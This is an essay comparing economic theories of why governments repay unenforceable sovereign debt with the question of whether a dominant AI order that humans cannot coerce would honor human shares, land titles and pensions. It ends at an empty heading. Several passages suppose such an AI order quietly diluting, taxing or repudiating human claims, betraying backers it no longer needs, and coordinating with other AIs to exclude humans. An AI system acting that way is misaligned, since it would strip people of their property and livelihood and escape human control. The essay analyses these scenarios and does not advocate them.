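# Why sovereigns repay debts no court can enforce, and whether a dominant AI order would honor human claims

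## Debts without a court, and what human claims on AI have in common with them

Sovereign debt is money that a national government owes to banks, bondholders, other governments, or international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund (2025), in *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution*, describe these debts as ordinary contracts, except that the promise to repay often has less legal force than a private borrower's. Foreign lenders in particular have little power to make a government pay. Governments mostly pay anyway, and economists have argued for more than forty years about why.

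If AI systems came to run most of the economy and humans could no longer coerce them, people would still hold shares, bonds, land titles and pension rights, but their value would depend on whether the AI systems honored them. Governments are the best-documented case of a debtor that nobody can compel, so their reasons for paying may help us judge whether AI systems would honor human claims.

### Why a government is not a bankrupt company

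When a company stops paying, its creditors can sue, and a court can make it hand over assets, restructure its debts or, at the extreme, shut down and sell what remains. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) gives two reasons why this works badly against governments. Most of what a government has, including its future income, lies inside its own borders, and it cannot credibly promise to surrender any of it after a default. The law also protects much of what it keeps abroad.

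That protection comes from sovereign immunity, the principle that a state must consent before anyone can sue it in another state's courts, on the reasoning that states are legal equals and should not judge one another. In the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, immunity was absolute and covered even commercial dealings with private foreigners. An unpaid bondholder could do little except try the defaulter's own courts or ask his own government to apply pressure.

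Immunity has since shrunk. In the 1950s the United States began to favor narrower immunity, partly because it disliked protecting Soviet state companies that did business on American soil. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lets private parties sue foreign governments in US courts over commercial activity, and Britain passed a similar law in 1978. American courts treat issuing bonds as commercial activity, and bond contracts also routinely waive whatever immunity is left.

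A creditor today can usually sue a foreign government and often win, but collecting the money is hard. Creditors typically can't seize a central bank's foreign reserves, because the law treats the bank as separate from the government and not liable for its debts. Some governments have also placed assets with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which has its own legal protections. A few investors have forced good settlements through the courts, but as of 2009 Panizza and colleagues still considered full repayment the exception.

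### Default in numbers

Suppose a government borrows $100 for a year at 10 percent, while a borrower that everyone trusts to repay pays 4 percent. The extra six percentage points are the spread. At the end of the year the government owes $110, and if it does not pay that in full and on time, it is in default. It may then negotiate a restructuring, an agreement that replaces the old debt with smaller or later payments. If the lenders accept a new bond worth $66, they lose $44 of the $110, a haircut of 40 percent. If the government instead refuses to recognize the debt at all, which is called repudiation, the lenders could lose everything.

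The same figures give a rough estimate of the default risk that the spread compensates for. A lender who cares only about the average outcome needs an expected return of at least the $104 that the safe borrower would have returned. If the only alternative to full payment is the 40 percent haircut, with probability *p*, the lender breaks even when 110(1 − *p*) + 66*p* = 104, so *p* is 6/44, or about 14 percent. If the alternative is total repudiation, the break-even probability is only 6/110, or about 5.5 percent.

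Statistical work usually treats default as a yes-or-no event, which hides differences between defaults. Gill, in *Rethinking sovereign default*, reviews a typology by the political economist Jerome Roos that runs from rescheduling through restructuring and temporary suspension to repudiation. Few investors would equate Soviet Russia's repudiation of 1918 with Greece's negotiated restructuring of 2012. Gill adds two odder kinds of default. Each year in the 1920s, Germany paid France slightly less in reparations than it owed, but never by enough to provoke a response. In the spring of 1979, the US Treasury accidentally paid some small investors late after Congress was slow to act on the debt ceiling and the Treasury's own operations broke down.

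The kind that matters most for theory is strategic default, in which a government could pay but expects to do better by not paying.

### The puzzle of repayment

If a government loses nothing by strategic default, it will keep the $110 when the payment falls due. A lender who foresees this will not lend the $100. A higher interest rate does not help, because it only raises the sum that the government will not pay. On this reasoning, nobody should lend to a foreign government.

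Yet the sovereign debt market is enormous. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, point out that governments of low- and middle-income countries borrow far more than theory predicts, even when the theory allows for substantial costs of default. One standard model they describe supports debts of about 15 percent of annual national income, less than real governments carry.

Repayment has also held up under strain. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, more than $80 billion left emerging markets almost overnight, and forecasters expected dozens of defaults. A record six governments defaulted in 2020, and two more did in 2021. The others kept paying, and many took on new debt.

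Default must therefore cost something, or paying must bring something in. The main candidates are these:

- A government that defaults may find it harder or dearer to borrow again.
- Creditors or their governments may impose direct sanctions, such as seizing assets abroad or obstructing trade, and can bargain over whether to do so.
- Lenders may excuse a shortfall that they can see was bad luck, which gives a government reason to pay whenever it visibly can.
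- Cheating lenders may damage a general reputation, so that investors, trading partners or allies trust the government less too.
- Default may hurt the debtor's own economy, for instance by weakening its banks or driving out capital.
- Politicians who default may lose office.
- Some governments may pay, or refuse to, because of what kind of state they take themselves to be.

Panizza and colleagues found limited support for the idea that governments repay to avoid sanctions or exclusion from borrowing, and more for the idea that they repay to avoid damage at home. Most of the reasons on the list seem to depend on the debtor still wanting something from others, such as new loans, trade, trust, a working banking system or votes. Only the reason based on identity could persuade a debtor that wanted nothing from anyone to repay.

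### Who would owe what to whom

In the AI case, the debtor is a dominant AI order, meaning one AI system, or many acting under shared rules, that humans cannot coerce. The creditors are humans, whose claims include company shares, bonds, land, pensions and promised transfers such as a universal basic income.

"Debtor" here means whoever decides in practice whether a claim is honored. Applying it to the AI order stretches the word, because the formal debtor for a pension is a fund or a government. But if AI systems ran the fund, the land registry and the police, they would decide whether the pension arrived.

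Some people already expect to live on such claims. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, traces one version of this expectation to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that humans could retire on income from what they own, provided that both humans and AI accept the law. *On Owning Galaxies*, a blog post, criticizes a grander version in which today's shareholders would come to own the cosmos. It objects that nobody has given a solid argument for why property rights would survive.

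A lender to a government hands over cash, while humans contribute to AI in more scattered ways. Investors pay to develop and run the systems, and internet users wrote much of the training text, generally with no thought of repayment. *The case for AI property rights*, by the blogger Guive, proposes the nearest thing to a loan. AIs would have the right to earn wages and own property, and would use their income to repay developers for the cost of training and running them. But repayment would be voluntary, so developers would have to train AIs that are motivated to repay.

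Promised transfers, such as a basic income, rest on mutual dependence. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that democratic and egalitarian institutions grew partly out of this dependence, because owners of capital needed workers and skills. Capable AI and humanoid robots would end it, and elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho is writing about human elites, but an AI order with no use for human labor would have no such incentive either, and it might lack the fellow feeling that could restrain a human elite.

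### Where the comparison fits badly

Human claims on a dominant AI order differ from sovereign debts in three large ways. Humans may have nothing further to lend, the AI debtor may write and run the law, and many human claims are property rather than loans.

A finance minister who repays this year's bonds usually hopes to sell more next year. An AI order would have a similar reason to honor human claims only while humans could still supply something it wanted. In Mohseni's model, the gains from trading with humans fall to zero once AI no longer depends on them. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gets a more hopeful result by assuming that humans go on producing something the AI wants, zinc in his example, because the AI has better uses for its own computing power. A selfish but patient superintelligence then leaves them enough to keep producing. Much of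 the disagreement is about whether humans will still produce anything an AI wants.

A government has more control over the law governing some of its debts than others. If it has sold bonds under New York law, it can ignore a New York judgment but cannot change the law behind it, whereas it can change the law governing bonds issued at home. Gelpern and Panizza think economists have focused too much on immunity and neglected this authority to make the rules. A government that borrows in its own currency, for example, can repay in full while letting the currency lose value. Rich governments nonetheless borrow heavily under their own law, with almost no protective clauses in the contracts, so lenders do not always avoid a debtor with that much authority. But lenders can stop buying the bonds if they lose confidence, and humans facing a dominant AI order might have no equivalent option.

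Humans would also have no outside court like those in New York. Law could still protect them if somebody enforced it, but Mohseni observes that the enforcer would be either another AI, whose care for humans would matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment (making an AI's goals fit human interests). It also doesn't help humans much if AIs need law to deal with one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AIs could coordinate among themselves and leave humans out.

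The claims themselves also differ. A bond specifies a sum and a date, so everyone can see when the borrower has missed a payment. An ordinary share specifies neither, and a company can cut its dividend or issue a mass of new shares to somebody else while the old shareholders own exactly as many shares as before. A land title mostly requires other people to keep off. An AI order that wanted to shed such claims could tax them, dilute them or change the rules around them, and might never formally default. This gradual erosion would be hard to spot and harder to organize against. But property may have one advantage over a loan, because if AIs rely on property rights among themselves, robbing humans could make every AI owner less secure. This is the core of Guive's case.

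### What has reached print

The sovereign-debt literature has barely addressed human claims on AI. In its two founding models, Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz (1981) explained repayment by the wish to borrow again, and Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989) explained it by bargaining over sanctions. Searches up to late 2026, though not exhaustive, found no published work that puts an AI in the debtor's place in either model. Rogoff has written about AI and sovereign debt, but in *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* he asks whether growth from AI will rescue rich governments from their existing debts, and he advises against betting on it.

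Thompson's paper is the nearest formal work. It builds on theories of predatory rulers and of trade with bandits, but cites neither of the founding models of sovereign debt. The closest works it cites are Yoram Barzel's study of how medieval rulers confiscated the wealth of Jewish lenders and Douglass North and Barry Weingast's study of the institutions that made the English government's commitments credible in the seventeenth century. Where Thompson's model includes credit, the superintelligence is the lender rather than the borrower, paying in advance for goods that humans then owe it. Mohseni works from bargaining theory and the biology of mutualism, and cites no research on sovereign debt.

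The *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* also concerns promises made by humans, in deals where AIs behave safely for a fixed term and humans compensate them afterwards. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property so that both sides gain from many small trades. Their argument gives both sides a reason to keep trading, but not to honor old claims after trade has stopped.

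*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the bluntest answer to that harder question. It points out that people who rose to power have often betrayed backers they no longer needed, and that human honor is a peculiar product of evolution that we have little reason to expect in an AI. It may well be right about honor, but most of the economists' explanations for sovereign repayment don't rely on honor.

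## Theory: repaying in order to borrow again

Eaton and Gersovitz's explanation of repayment assumes only that a government expects to want another loan. By the end of the 1980s, Bulow and Rogoff had proved that the explanation fails if a government can still save after defaulting, and economists have argued since about when their proof applies.

### What the next loan is worth

*Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) models a country whose income rises and falls. The country borrows in bad years, such as when crops fail, and repays in good ones. When payment falls due, the government could keep the money, but private lenders would then refuse it credit forever, and it would have to get through each later bad year on that year's income alone. The government therefore weighs what it would save by defaulting now against being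 unable to borrow in all those bad years.

The prospect of borrowing again only motivates repayment if there is no known last loan. A government that plans to borrow for a while and then stop will keep repaying as long as its new loans exceed its repayments, and will repudiate its debt once they don't. Lenders who foresee this won't lend to it.

Suppose a government's income alternates between 110 in good years and 90 in bad ones, and it would prefer a steady 100. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption that losing a tenth of one's income hurts equally at any income, the government would give up about 0.5 percent of its average income to be rid of the swings. If only borrowing can remove them, access to credit is worth that much each year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, receiving 0.5 percent of income every year forever is worth 0.5/0.05 = 10 percent of a year's income today. A government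 that owes this amount gains as much as it loses by defaulting, so no larger debt is safe. In general, if access is worth a share *b* of income each year and the government discounts the future at rate *d*, the ceiling on safe debt is *b*/*d* of a year's income.

The ceiling drops quickly as the benefit shrinks. If income alternates between 105 and 95, smoothing is worth only an eighth of a percent of income, and the formula gives a ceiling of 2.5 percent. But a loan of 2.5 can't even out swings of 5, so access is worth less than an eighth of a percent, and the true ceiling is close to zero. Doubling the original swings makes smoothing worth about 2 percent a year and raises the ceiling to 40 percent. Greater impatience also lowers the ceiling. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the original ceiling of 10 would be 5.

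Eaton and Gersovitz reach the same qualitative result, that lenders can safely lend more to a country with a more variable income, provided everyone can predict the variation. In that case no government defaults, because no one lends above the ceiling. But the possibility of default still keeps some countries from borrowing as much as they want to and would repay.

Unpredictable income complicates this. A run of bad harvests may leave a government with a debt due just when it can least spare the money and is most tempted to default. Lenders can keep loans small enough that the government will repay even then, charge a premium and accept some defaults, or refinance the debt until income recovers. Refinancing requires them to tell bad luck from bad management. More variable income makes losing credit more painful but also makes desperate years more likely, so it may raise or lower the ceiling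 on borrowing.

Growth also complicates the theory. A fast-growing country wants to borrow against its future income, but once it is rich it may never need to borrow again, so it may have less reason to repay, as Eaton and Gersovitz concede. Crawford (1987), in *International Lending, Long-Term Credit Relationships, and Dynamic Contract Theory*, summarizes their formal result as an ambiguous relation between growth and the credit ceiling.

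Saving is an even bigger problem for the theory. Eaton and Gersovitz knew that a country can also get through a bad year by drawing on reserves or foreign investments, or by having built irrigation dams. They thought a defaulter would struggle to use reserves or investments, because creditors might confiscate whatever it held abroad and leave it with gold that earns no interest. But Crawford points out that their model rules out saving by the borrower when income is uncertain. That assumption is bound to make access to credit look valuable, because a country that can't borrow has to live on each year's income.

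### Saving instead of repaying

In *Sovereign Debt*, a separate paper from their model of bargaining over sanctions, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) let the defaulter save. In the example above, the government borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 10.5 in the next good one, so it can spend 100 in bad years and 99.5 in good ones. Suppose it defaults in a good year. It keeps the 10.5, deposits 10 with a foreign bank at the same 5 percent, and spends 100. When the harvest fails a year later, the deposit has grown to 10.5 and the government can spend 100.5. In the next good year it deposits 10 again. It can now spend 0.5 more every year than before it defaulted, without needing to borrow.

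A bank deposit is enough here because good and bad years alternate predictably. For uncertain income, Bulow and Rogoff use cash-in-advance contracts, which are prepaid insurance. The country pays an investor a premium now, and next year the investor pays back an amount that depends on how things turned out. That amount can be zero but never negative, and on average it equals the premium plus interest at the market rate. An investor can sell such a contract even to a country with a long record of default, because the country owes nothing after it pays the premium.

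The proof compares the old loan with a series of these contracts. Let *y* be the country's income this year and *W* the market value of its income from this year onward. Let *P* be the payment it owes lenders this year (negative when lenders pay the country) and *D* the present value of the payments they expect from this year onward.

1. Lenders can't expect to receive more than everything the country will ever produce, so *D* never exceeds some fraction *k* of *W*. Take the smallest fraction for which this always holds.
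2. Suppose *k* is above zero. Then at some point the debt must come so close to its limit *kW* that it exceeds *k*(*W* − *y*), the same fraction of future income with this year's left out. The government stops paying its lenders at that point.
3. Instead of *P*, it pays *P* − [*D* − *k*(*W* − *y*)] for a prepaid contract. The bracket is positive, so this costs less than the payment it has just skipped.
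4. The contract pays out *kW* − *D* next year, at next year's values of *W* and *D*. On average that is the premium plus market interest, so investors are willing to sell it. And because *D* never exceeds *kW*, the payout is never negative.
5. Each year after that, the government collects the payout and buys another contract of the same kind. Its net cost is *P* − *ky*, which is what it would have paid under the old loan, less a fraction *k* of its income.

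The government therefore has at least as much to spend in the year it defaults as it would if it repaid, and more in every later year. So it will default, and lenders who foresee this won't lend. Only a *k* of zero avoids the contradiction, so a reputation for repaying supports no debt.

The argument assumes only that the government prefers more to less, however patient or averse to risk it is. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lenders must be able to harm a defaulter directly, and that the value of this harm caps what they can safely lend, however good the government's record of repayment.

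### Three assumptions

The argument requires that the defaulter can save on market terms, in contracts whose payouts depend on roughly the same events as the old loan's did. Bulow and Rogoff think this is realistic for most risks, since commodity prices and world demand affect many countries at once and investors already trade these risks. Where the contracts match the old loan poorly, some debt backed by reputation could survive, though they expect the amount to be small. They conjecture, but don't fully prove, that the same logic holds for governments that know things about their economies that investors don't.

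The argument also requires lenders to compete. If one bank could offer the country a service that no rival could, the country would lose by leaving it, and the bank could safely lend up to the cost of switching. Bulow and Rogoff doubt that this cost is large compared with most countries' debts.

Finally, *W* has to be finite. If income grows at 3 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, all future income is worth roughly fifty years of current income. At 4.5 percent growth it is worth about two hundred years, and at 5 percent or more the sum is infinite. Bulow and Rogoff rule out this last case by assumption because it would let a country pay old lenders with money from new ones forever, as in a Ponzi scheme.

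*Sovereign Debt*, a survey by Aguiar and Amador (2013), describes an obvious rejoinder to the idea that a country could default and save instead. If foreign courts make banks honor a defaulter's deposits, the unpaid lender can ask those same courts to seize them. Bulow and Rogoff would agree, and they think such seizures are why countries can't simply default and switch to saving. But this explains repayment by legal enforcement rather than reputation. To explain it by reputation alone, one has to change an assumption.

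### Lenders who would steal the deposit

In Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998), no court can force either the government or the foreign bank to pay. Bulow and Rogoff had assumed that the bank would be bound by its contracts. Without that assumption, a government that defaults and then buys prepaid insurance has no legal means of making the bank pay out.

With a single lender, the arrangement works much like barter over time. The lender pays the country in bad years, and the country pays the lender in good ones. If the country skips a payment, the lender stops paying until the country makes a payment large enough to give him all the remaining gains from their relationship. The suspension can last as little as one period, yet it hurts the country as much as permanent exclusion would. It is also a more believable threat, because a lender who had sworn never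 to deal with the country again would be tempted to relent, since both would gain from starting over. Here, the lender gains by insisting on his terms.

Rival lenders complicate matters because a country that defaults could borrow from one of them instead. Kletzer and Wright answer that the new lender should expect not to be repaid. When repayment is due, the original lender can offer to take the country back for a smaller payment, and the country will accept and leave the new lender unpaid. If the country instead pays the new lender first, as it would for insurance, the new lender does best to keep the money. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheat the cheater", and they cite the economic historian Avner Greif's finding that medieval Maghribi traders punished cheats in a similar way.

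This answers Bulow and Rogoff on their own terms, but it shows only that lending can survive without courts. The result requires the parties to be patient enough, and the model always has another equilibrium in which nobody ever pays anybody. The model also assumes a single good that nobody can store. A country that could store it would have less need of a bank, and real defaulters can often find somewhere to keep their savings, even if only in gold.

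Aguiar and Amador describe two related replies. In one, by Mark Wright, a few banks could commit to honoring a defaulter's deposits but choose not to take them, to avoid disrupting established lending relationships. In the other, by Amador, rival political groups share power in the debtor country, and each would spend any savings before the others could, so the country can't save as Bulow and Rogoff's plan requires.

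### Interest rates below growth

The assumption of finite value matters. In *Bubbles and Private Liquidity*, Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2003) find that borrowing sustains itself in a competitive market if the interest rate is below the economy's growth rate, even when the only punishment for default is the loss of future credit.

Suppose a government owes 100, pays 2 percent interest and has an economy growing at 3 percent. If its debt grows in line with the economy, it borrows 3 in the first year and pays 2 in interest, which leaves it with 1 to spend. This surplus then grows with the economy each year. The government never has to pay its lenders more than it receives from them, so defaulting would save it nothing and lose it the yearly surplus. The saving plan also fails, because a deposit earning 2 percent falls behind an economy growing at 3 percent.

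In Hellwig and Lorenzoni's account, lenders accept such low returns because safe, easily sold assets are scarce. Anyone who fears a bad year wants to hold such assets, and if few borrowers can make credible promises to repay, savers bid up the price of the promises that exist. Weak enforcement may therefore help produce the low interest rates that make debt possible without enforcement. The debt then behaves like a bubble, an asset worth more than the payments behind it because its owner expects to sell it to someone else. *Bubble Economics* (2023) describes a later result by Hellwig and Lorenzoni that self-enforcing private debt supports the same outcomes as a bubble or unbacked government debt.

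Land can rule this out. *Bubble Economics* also presents an argument by Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford. Suppose an asset pays its owners at least a fixed share of the economy's income every year, say 5 percent. If all future income had infinite value, so would that share, and nobody could afford the asset. People buy and sell land at finite prices, so in an economy where land rents keep up with income, future income must have finite value, and Bulow and Rogoff's assumption holds.

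In the model of *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025), however, interest rates are right at the boundary where future income still has infinite value, without staying persistently below growth. Part of the price of land in this model is a bubble, and the government can replace some of that bubble with debt that it rolls over forever, without changing interest rates or anyone's consumption. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis also argue that, under certain conditions, creditors can rely on a debtor's interest in its reputation alone. The dispute is still open, and much of it is about which economies meet the conditions.

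### A government that might be honest

The theories so far assume lenders know that the debtor will repay only when repaying is in its interest. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, suppose instead that lenders can't tell whether they face a committed government, which cannot default, or an opportunistic one, which can. The government's type switches back and forth over time, unseen by lenders, as might happen when one group of politicians replaces another.

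This is closer to what most people mean by reputation, a guess about character. Suppose lenders initially think a government is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, and that an opportunistic one defaults with probability 10 percent in any year. After ten years of payment, the chance that it is committed has risen from 50 to about 74 percent, and the estimated risk of default in the coming year has fallen from 5 to about 2.6 percent. These estimates would change more slowly if governments could switch between types. Lenders will accept a lower spread as the estimated risk falls, so an opportunistic government that wants to go on borrowing has a reason to keep repaying for a while longer in order to look committed.

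Bulow and Rogoff had considered lenders who are unsure of a country's tastes, and found that this uncertainty made no difference as long as the country prefers more to less. Their argument doesn't apply to a committed government, because such a government pays even when it would do better to default. Its payments can cover lenders' losses on opportunists, which allows opportunists to borrow. But some debtors must really be unable to cheat, or at least lenders must believe they are. The model can explain why an opportunist would imitate these debtors, but not why they exist.

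### A debtor that finances itself

An AI order that ran most of the economy would have little use for human credit, so on Eaton and Gersovitz's reasoning, the ceiling on the debt it would repay would be low relative to its income. That ceiling could still be high by today's standards. Suppose access to human lenders were worth 0.001 percent of the AI order's income each year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the ceiling would be 0.02 percent of a year's income. If that income were a thousand times the size of today's world economy, the ceiling would equal a fifth of today's world output. A small benefit might therefore be enough to support large human claims, but if the benefit were zero, the ceiling would also be zero, however patient the AI order was.

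Under Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, zero is the more likely figure. The AI order could stockpile energy and materials or build spare capacity, and if it consisted of many systems with separate fortunes, they could insure one another. Humans couldn't insure them against a disaster that struck all of them at once, and neither could anyone else, so the AI order would lose no protection by defaulting on humans.

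Kletzer and Wright's punishment would be hard to apply to a dominant AI. It works only if the original lender can tempt the defaulter away from its new partners, and humans with nothing to offer couldn't do that. An AI that had cheated humans could then trade safely with other AIs, unless they had some reason to refuse. Amador and Phelan's model gives more reason for hope, because a committed AI would repay whether or not it wanted another loan. An opportunistic AI would have a reason to imitate it only while human trust was still useful.

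Very fast growth alone probably wouldn't make the value of future income infinite and so rescue reputation as a reason to repay. Whether that value is finite depends on growth relative to the interest rate, and faster growth tends to raise both. In the textbook growth model with logarithmic utility, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus a margin for impatience, so growth of 30 percent a year with 1 percent impatience goes with an interest rate of 31 percent, and the value of future income stays finite. Twenty years of 30 percent growth would multiply income by about 190, but the value would still be finite if growth then settled below the interest rate. Santos and Woodford's argument would also apply if land, or whatever else was scarce in the AI economy, earned a steady share of income and had a market price.

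The exceptions are conceivable. A perfectly patient AI order would bring the textbook interest rate down to exactly the growth rate, and a severe shortage of safe assets could push it lower. But the debt that survives under those conditions would poorly suit most holders of human claims. In the example with 2 percent interest and 3 percent growth, the debtor receives more from its creditors each year than it pays them. One person could still retire by selling a claim to someone else, but humans as a group could not live on their claims, because they would be lending the AI order more each year than it paid them. To keep lending that much, they would need their own incomes to keep pace with the AI order's growth.

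## Theory: bargaining over the gains from trade

If reputation alone can't make a government repay, its lenders need some way to punish default. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) assumes that lenders can obstruct a defaulter's trade. They rarely have to, because both sides do better by agreeing on a payment. The model calculates how large a payment the threat can secure.

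### What creditors can obstruct

Foreign creditors can't reach a debtor's farms and mines, but its exports have to leave the country. A bank whose claim a foreign court will uphold can try to seize cargoes, bank accounts, or computers that the debtor has bought but not yet shipped home. To avoid this, the debtor has to trade by roundabout routes or through front companies. It will also struggle to get letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter who may know nothing about the buyer. Peruvian officials estimated that getting around such obstacles after a total default would cost 10 to 15 percent of the value of Peru's trade.

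The model reduces all this to four numbers:

- *ȳ* is the country's yearly output of a good that it can consume at home, store or export.
- *P* is what a unit of that good fetches abroad, measured in foreign goods. A unit consumed at home is worth 1, so the country gains *P* − 1 by exporting it.
- *β* is the share of its export revenue that the country loses if it trades while in default.
- *r* is the world interest rate, which lenders use to value future payments.

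A government that refuses to pay can do two things with each unit of output. It can consume the unit at home, which is worth 1, or export it in spite of the creditors and keep *P*(1 − *β*). If it pays, it can trade freely and keep *P* minus the payment. So the most it will pay per unit is the smaller of *βP* and *P* − 1. Multiplying by output and dividing by the interest rate turns this yearly payment into a limit on debt:

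debt limit = min(*β*, (*P* − 1)/*P*) × *Pȳ*/*r*

The last term, *Pȳ*/*r*, is the present value of everything the country will ever produce, sold abroad at full price. The first term is the share of that value that creditors can get. That share is *β* if a defaulter would be better off continuing to export, and (*P* − 1)/*P*, the gain from trade as a share of export revenue, if it would be better off stopping.

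Take an output of 1, a loss from obstruction of 15 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Price abroad (*P*) | Loss from obstructed trade (*β*) | Gain from trade, as a share of revenue | Highest yearly payment | Debt limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 50% | 0.30 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 15% | 9.1% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the price is 2, a defaulter would keep exporting and accept the 15 percent loss. Creditors who could double that loss could also double the debt limit, to 12. When the price is 1.1, a defaulter would consume its own goods, since exporting them past the creditors would bring in only 0.935 per unit. Harsher sanctions would not help creditors here, because even a complete blockade would deprive the country of only the 0.10 a year it gains from trade, and it would never pay more than that. When the price is 1, the country has no reason to trade, so creditors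 have no trade gains to threaten.

The limit is very sensitive to the price when the gains from trade are small. If *P* falls from 1.1 to 1.05, a drop of less than 5 percent, the limit falls by half. The creditors bear the whole loss, because the country was already keeping no more than it would have had if it had consumed its output at home.

Bulow and Rogoff argue that even modest sanctions could explain the repayments of the 1980s. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had a combined output of $433 billion in 1984. By their calculation, losing less than 3 percent of that output to disrupted trade would have hurt the three countries more than paying 5 percent of their external debt every year. They admit that such estimates are imprecise.

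### Haggling while the goods wait

So far the creditors have been able to make a final offer that the government must accept or reject. If the government can make offers of its own, it may be able to pay less. Bulow and Rogoff use the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, in which each side believes only the threats that the other would carry out.

Suppose a country has a load of bananas in port, and its creditors will let the shipment sail for a share of the revenue. The two sides take turns proposing the share, and both lose something each time an offer is rejected. The bananas rot at a rate *γ*, the creditors could be earning *r* on their money elsewhere, and the government discounts the future at a rate *δ*. Bulow and Rogoff assume that *δ* is higher than *r*, perhaps because the country's leaders don't know how long they will stay in office. This impatience is also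 why the government borrowed in the first place.

When the offers follow one another quickly, the two sides agree at once on the split at which a short delay would cost them equally. If the creditors' share is *q*, that means *q*(*γ* + *r*) = (1 − *q*)(*γ* + *δ*), or

*q* = (*γ* + *δ*)/(2*γ* + *δ* + *r*)

If the goods don't spoil, and the government discounts at 10 percent and the creditors at 5 percent, the creditors get two thirds of the gains from trade. At that split, both sides lose the same amount from a delay, because 5 percent of two thirds equals 10 percent of one third. If the goods spoil quickly, both sides are in a similar hurry and the split is closer to half and half.

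The creditors' share is the smallest of this bargaining figure, *β* and (*P* − 1)/*P*. Because the government is the more impatient side, the bargaining figure is always above one half, so it makes no difference to the examples in the table. It does matter when trade is very valuable and creditors can badly damage it. Suppose *P* is 5 and *β* is 80 percent. Creditors who could make a final offer would take 80 percent of the revenue, which would put the debt limit at 80. But if the government can hold out for a third of the revenue, it won't accept a fifth, and the limit falls to about 67.

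A rise in world interest rates can therefore help a debtor that already owes more than it can be made to pay. If *r* rises from 5 to 8 percent in the same example, the creditors become more eager to settle so they can invest their money elsewhere, and their share falls from 67 to 56 percent. Bulow and Rogoff suggest that this is one reason bank loans to developing countries lost so much value in the early 1980s, when real interest rates rose sharply.

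The "constant recontracting" of the title arises because only the creditors can bind themselves. They can sign a contract not to interfere with trade, and their own courts will enforce it. The government can promise payments for the next twenty years, but it can always ask for new terms. An impatient government also doesn't want to pay in advance for the freedom to trade later. In effect, the two sides bargain over each shipment separately, and past promises don't raise what the government pays.

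### Threats that stay unused

If the price is 2 and the government ships without a deal, it loses 0.30 a year. Suppose the creditors recover 0.10 of this, after their costs, by seizing goods, and the other 0.20 goes on detours, lawyers and detectives. Any payment between 0.10 and 0.30 would leave both sides better off. In the model they settle immediately, so nobody imposes the sanctions, but the threat of them still determines the whole payment. The creditors get the full 0.30 because the government's best alternative would cost it just as much.

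For this reason, the rarity of sanctions is weak evidence about whether governments fear them. Jesús Silva Herzog, Mexico's finance minister during the 1980s debt crisis, recalled that he considered refusing to pay but decided against it because Mexico imported 30 percent of its food. Corazon Aquino, president of the Philippines, said her government signed an agreement with its creditors under threat of losing trade credit.

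The threat to seize goods must be believable. In the model, this requires only that creditors make some profit from seizure, however small. If seizure cost them more than it brought in, the government would know they wouldn't do it, and they would collect nothing. Bulow and Rogoff think that lawsuits can be believable threats even when they look unprofitable, since a debtor may settle to be rid of the nuisance.

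Fernandez and Rosenthal (1988), in *Sovereign-Debt Renegotiations*, assume that penalties are never credible. In their model, a government that clears its debt gets a bonus, such as better access to international capital, which the creditor doesn't pay for. The creditor begins by forgiving just enough of the debt to make repaying the rest no worse for the government than ignoring it. The government then repays, and the creditor gets the entire gain from the settlement, a result Fernandez and Rosenthal found surprising. The model gives creditors a strong position without any power to punish, but only if the bonus is worth something. If the bonus is easier borrowing, Bulow and Rogoff's objection applies, since a government can save instead.

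Trade sanctions would also hurt people who had no part in the loan, such as exporters and taxpayers in the creditors' own countries. In Bulow and Rogoff (1988), *Multilateral Negotiations for Rescheduling Developing Country Debt*, debtor and creditors can exploit this by bargaining for side payments from those taxpayers. The payments might be tax breaks for the banks or more money for international lending agencies. If competing banks foresee the payments, they will lend more at the start, so the borrower gets the benefit.

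### Why defaults are partial

Suppose output is 0.5 in half of all years and 1.5 in the rest, the price is 2, and obstruction causes a loss of 15 percent. Creditors can then extract 0.15 in a bad year and 0.45 in a good one. A loan that the government will always repay in full can't require more than 0.15 a year, so it can't be larger than 3. But if the contract sets the payment at 0.45 every year, the government will pay in full in good years and negotiate the payment down to 0.15 in bad ones. The average payment is then 0.30, so lenders can safely advance 6. The government defaults on the contract in half of all years, but lenders still earn the market return they expected.

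Bulow and Rogoff argue that a contract demanding less in bad years might not work, because both sides may know how the economy is doing without being able to prove it in court, particularly if the government publishes the statistics. The parties can get the same result by setting a high face value and negotiating it down. This resembles the implicit insurance in some reputation models, except that the debtor's bargaining position determines the discount.

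This also explains why creditors can care so little about the official size of a debt. If a government owes 10 and creditors can only ever collect 6, forgiving 20 percent of the debt leaves it owing 8, and the claim is still worth 6. In July 1987 the investment bank Salomon Brothers bid 55 cents per dollar of Brazilian debt, 53 for Mexican and 11 for Peruvian. Bulow and Rogoff argue that at such prices, forgiving a tenth or a fifth of the debt would help debtors very little, and that the important negotiation is over how much cash they pay this year.

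### The case against reputation, 26 years later

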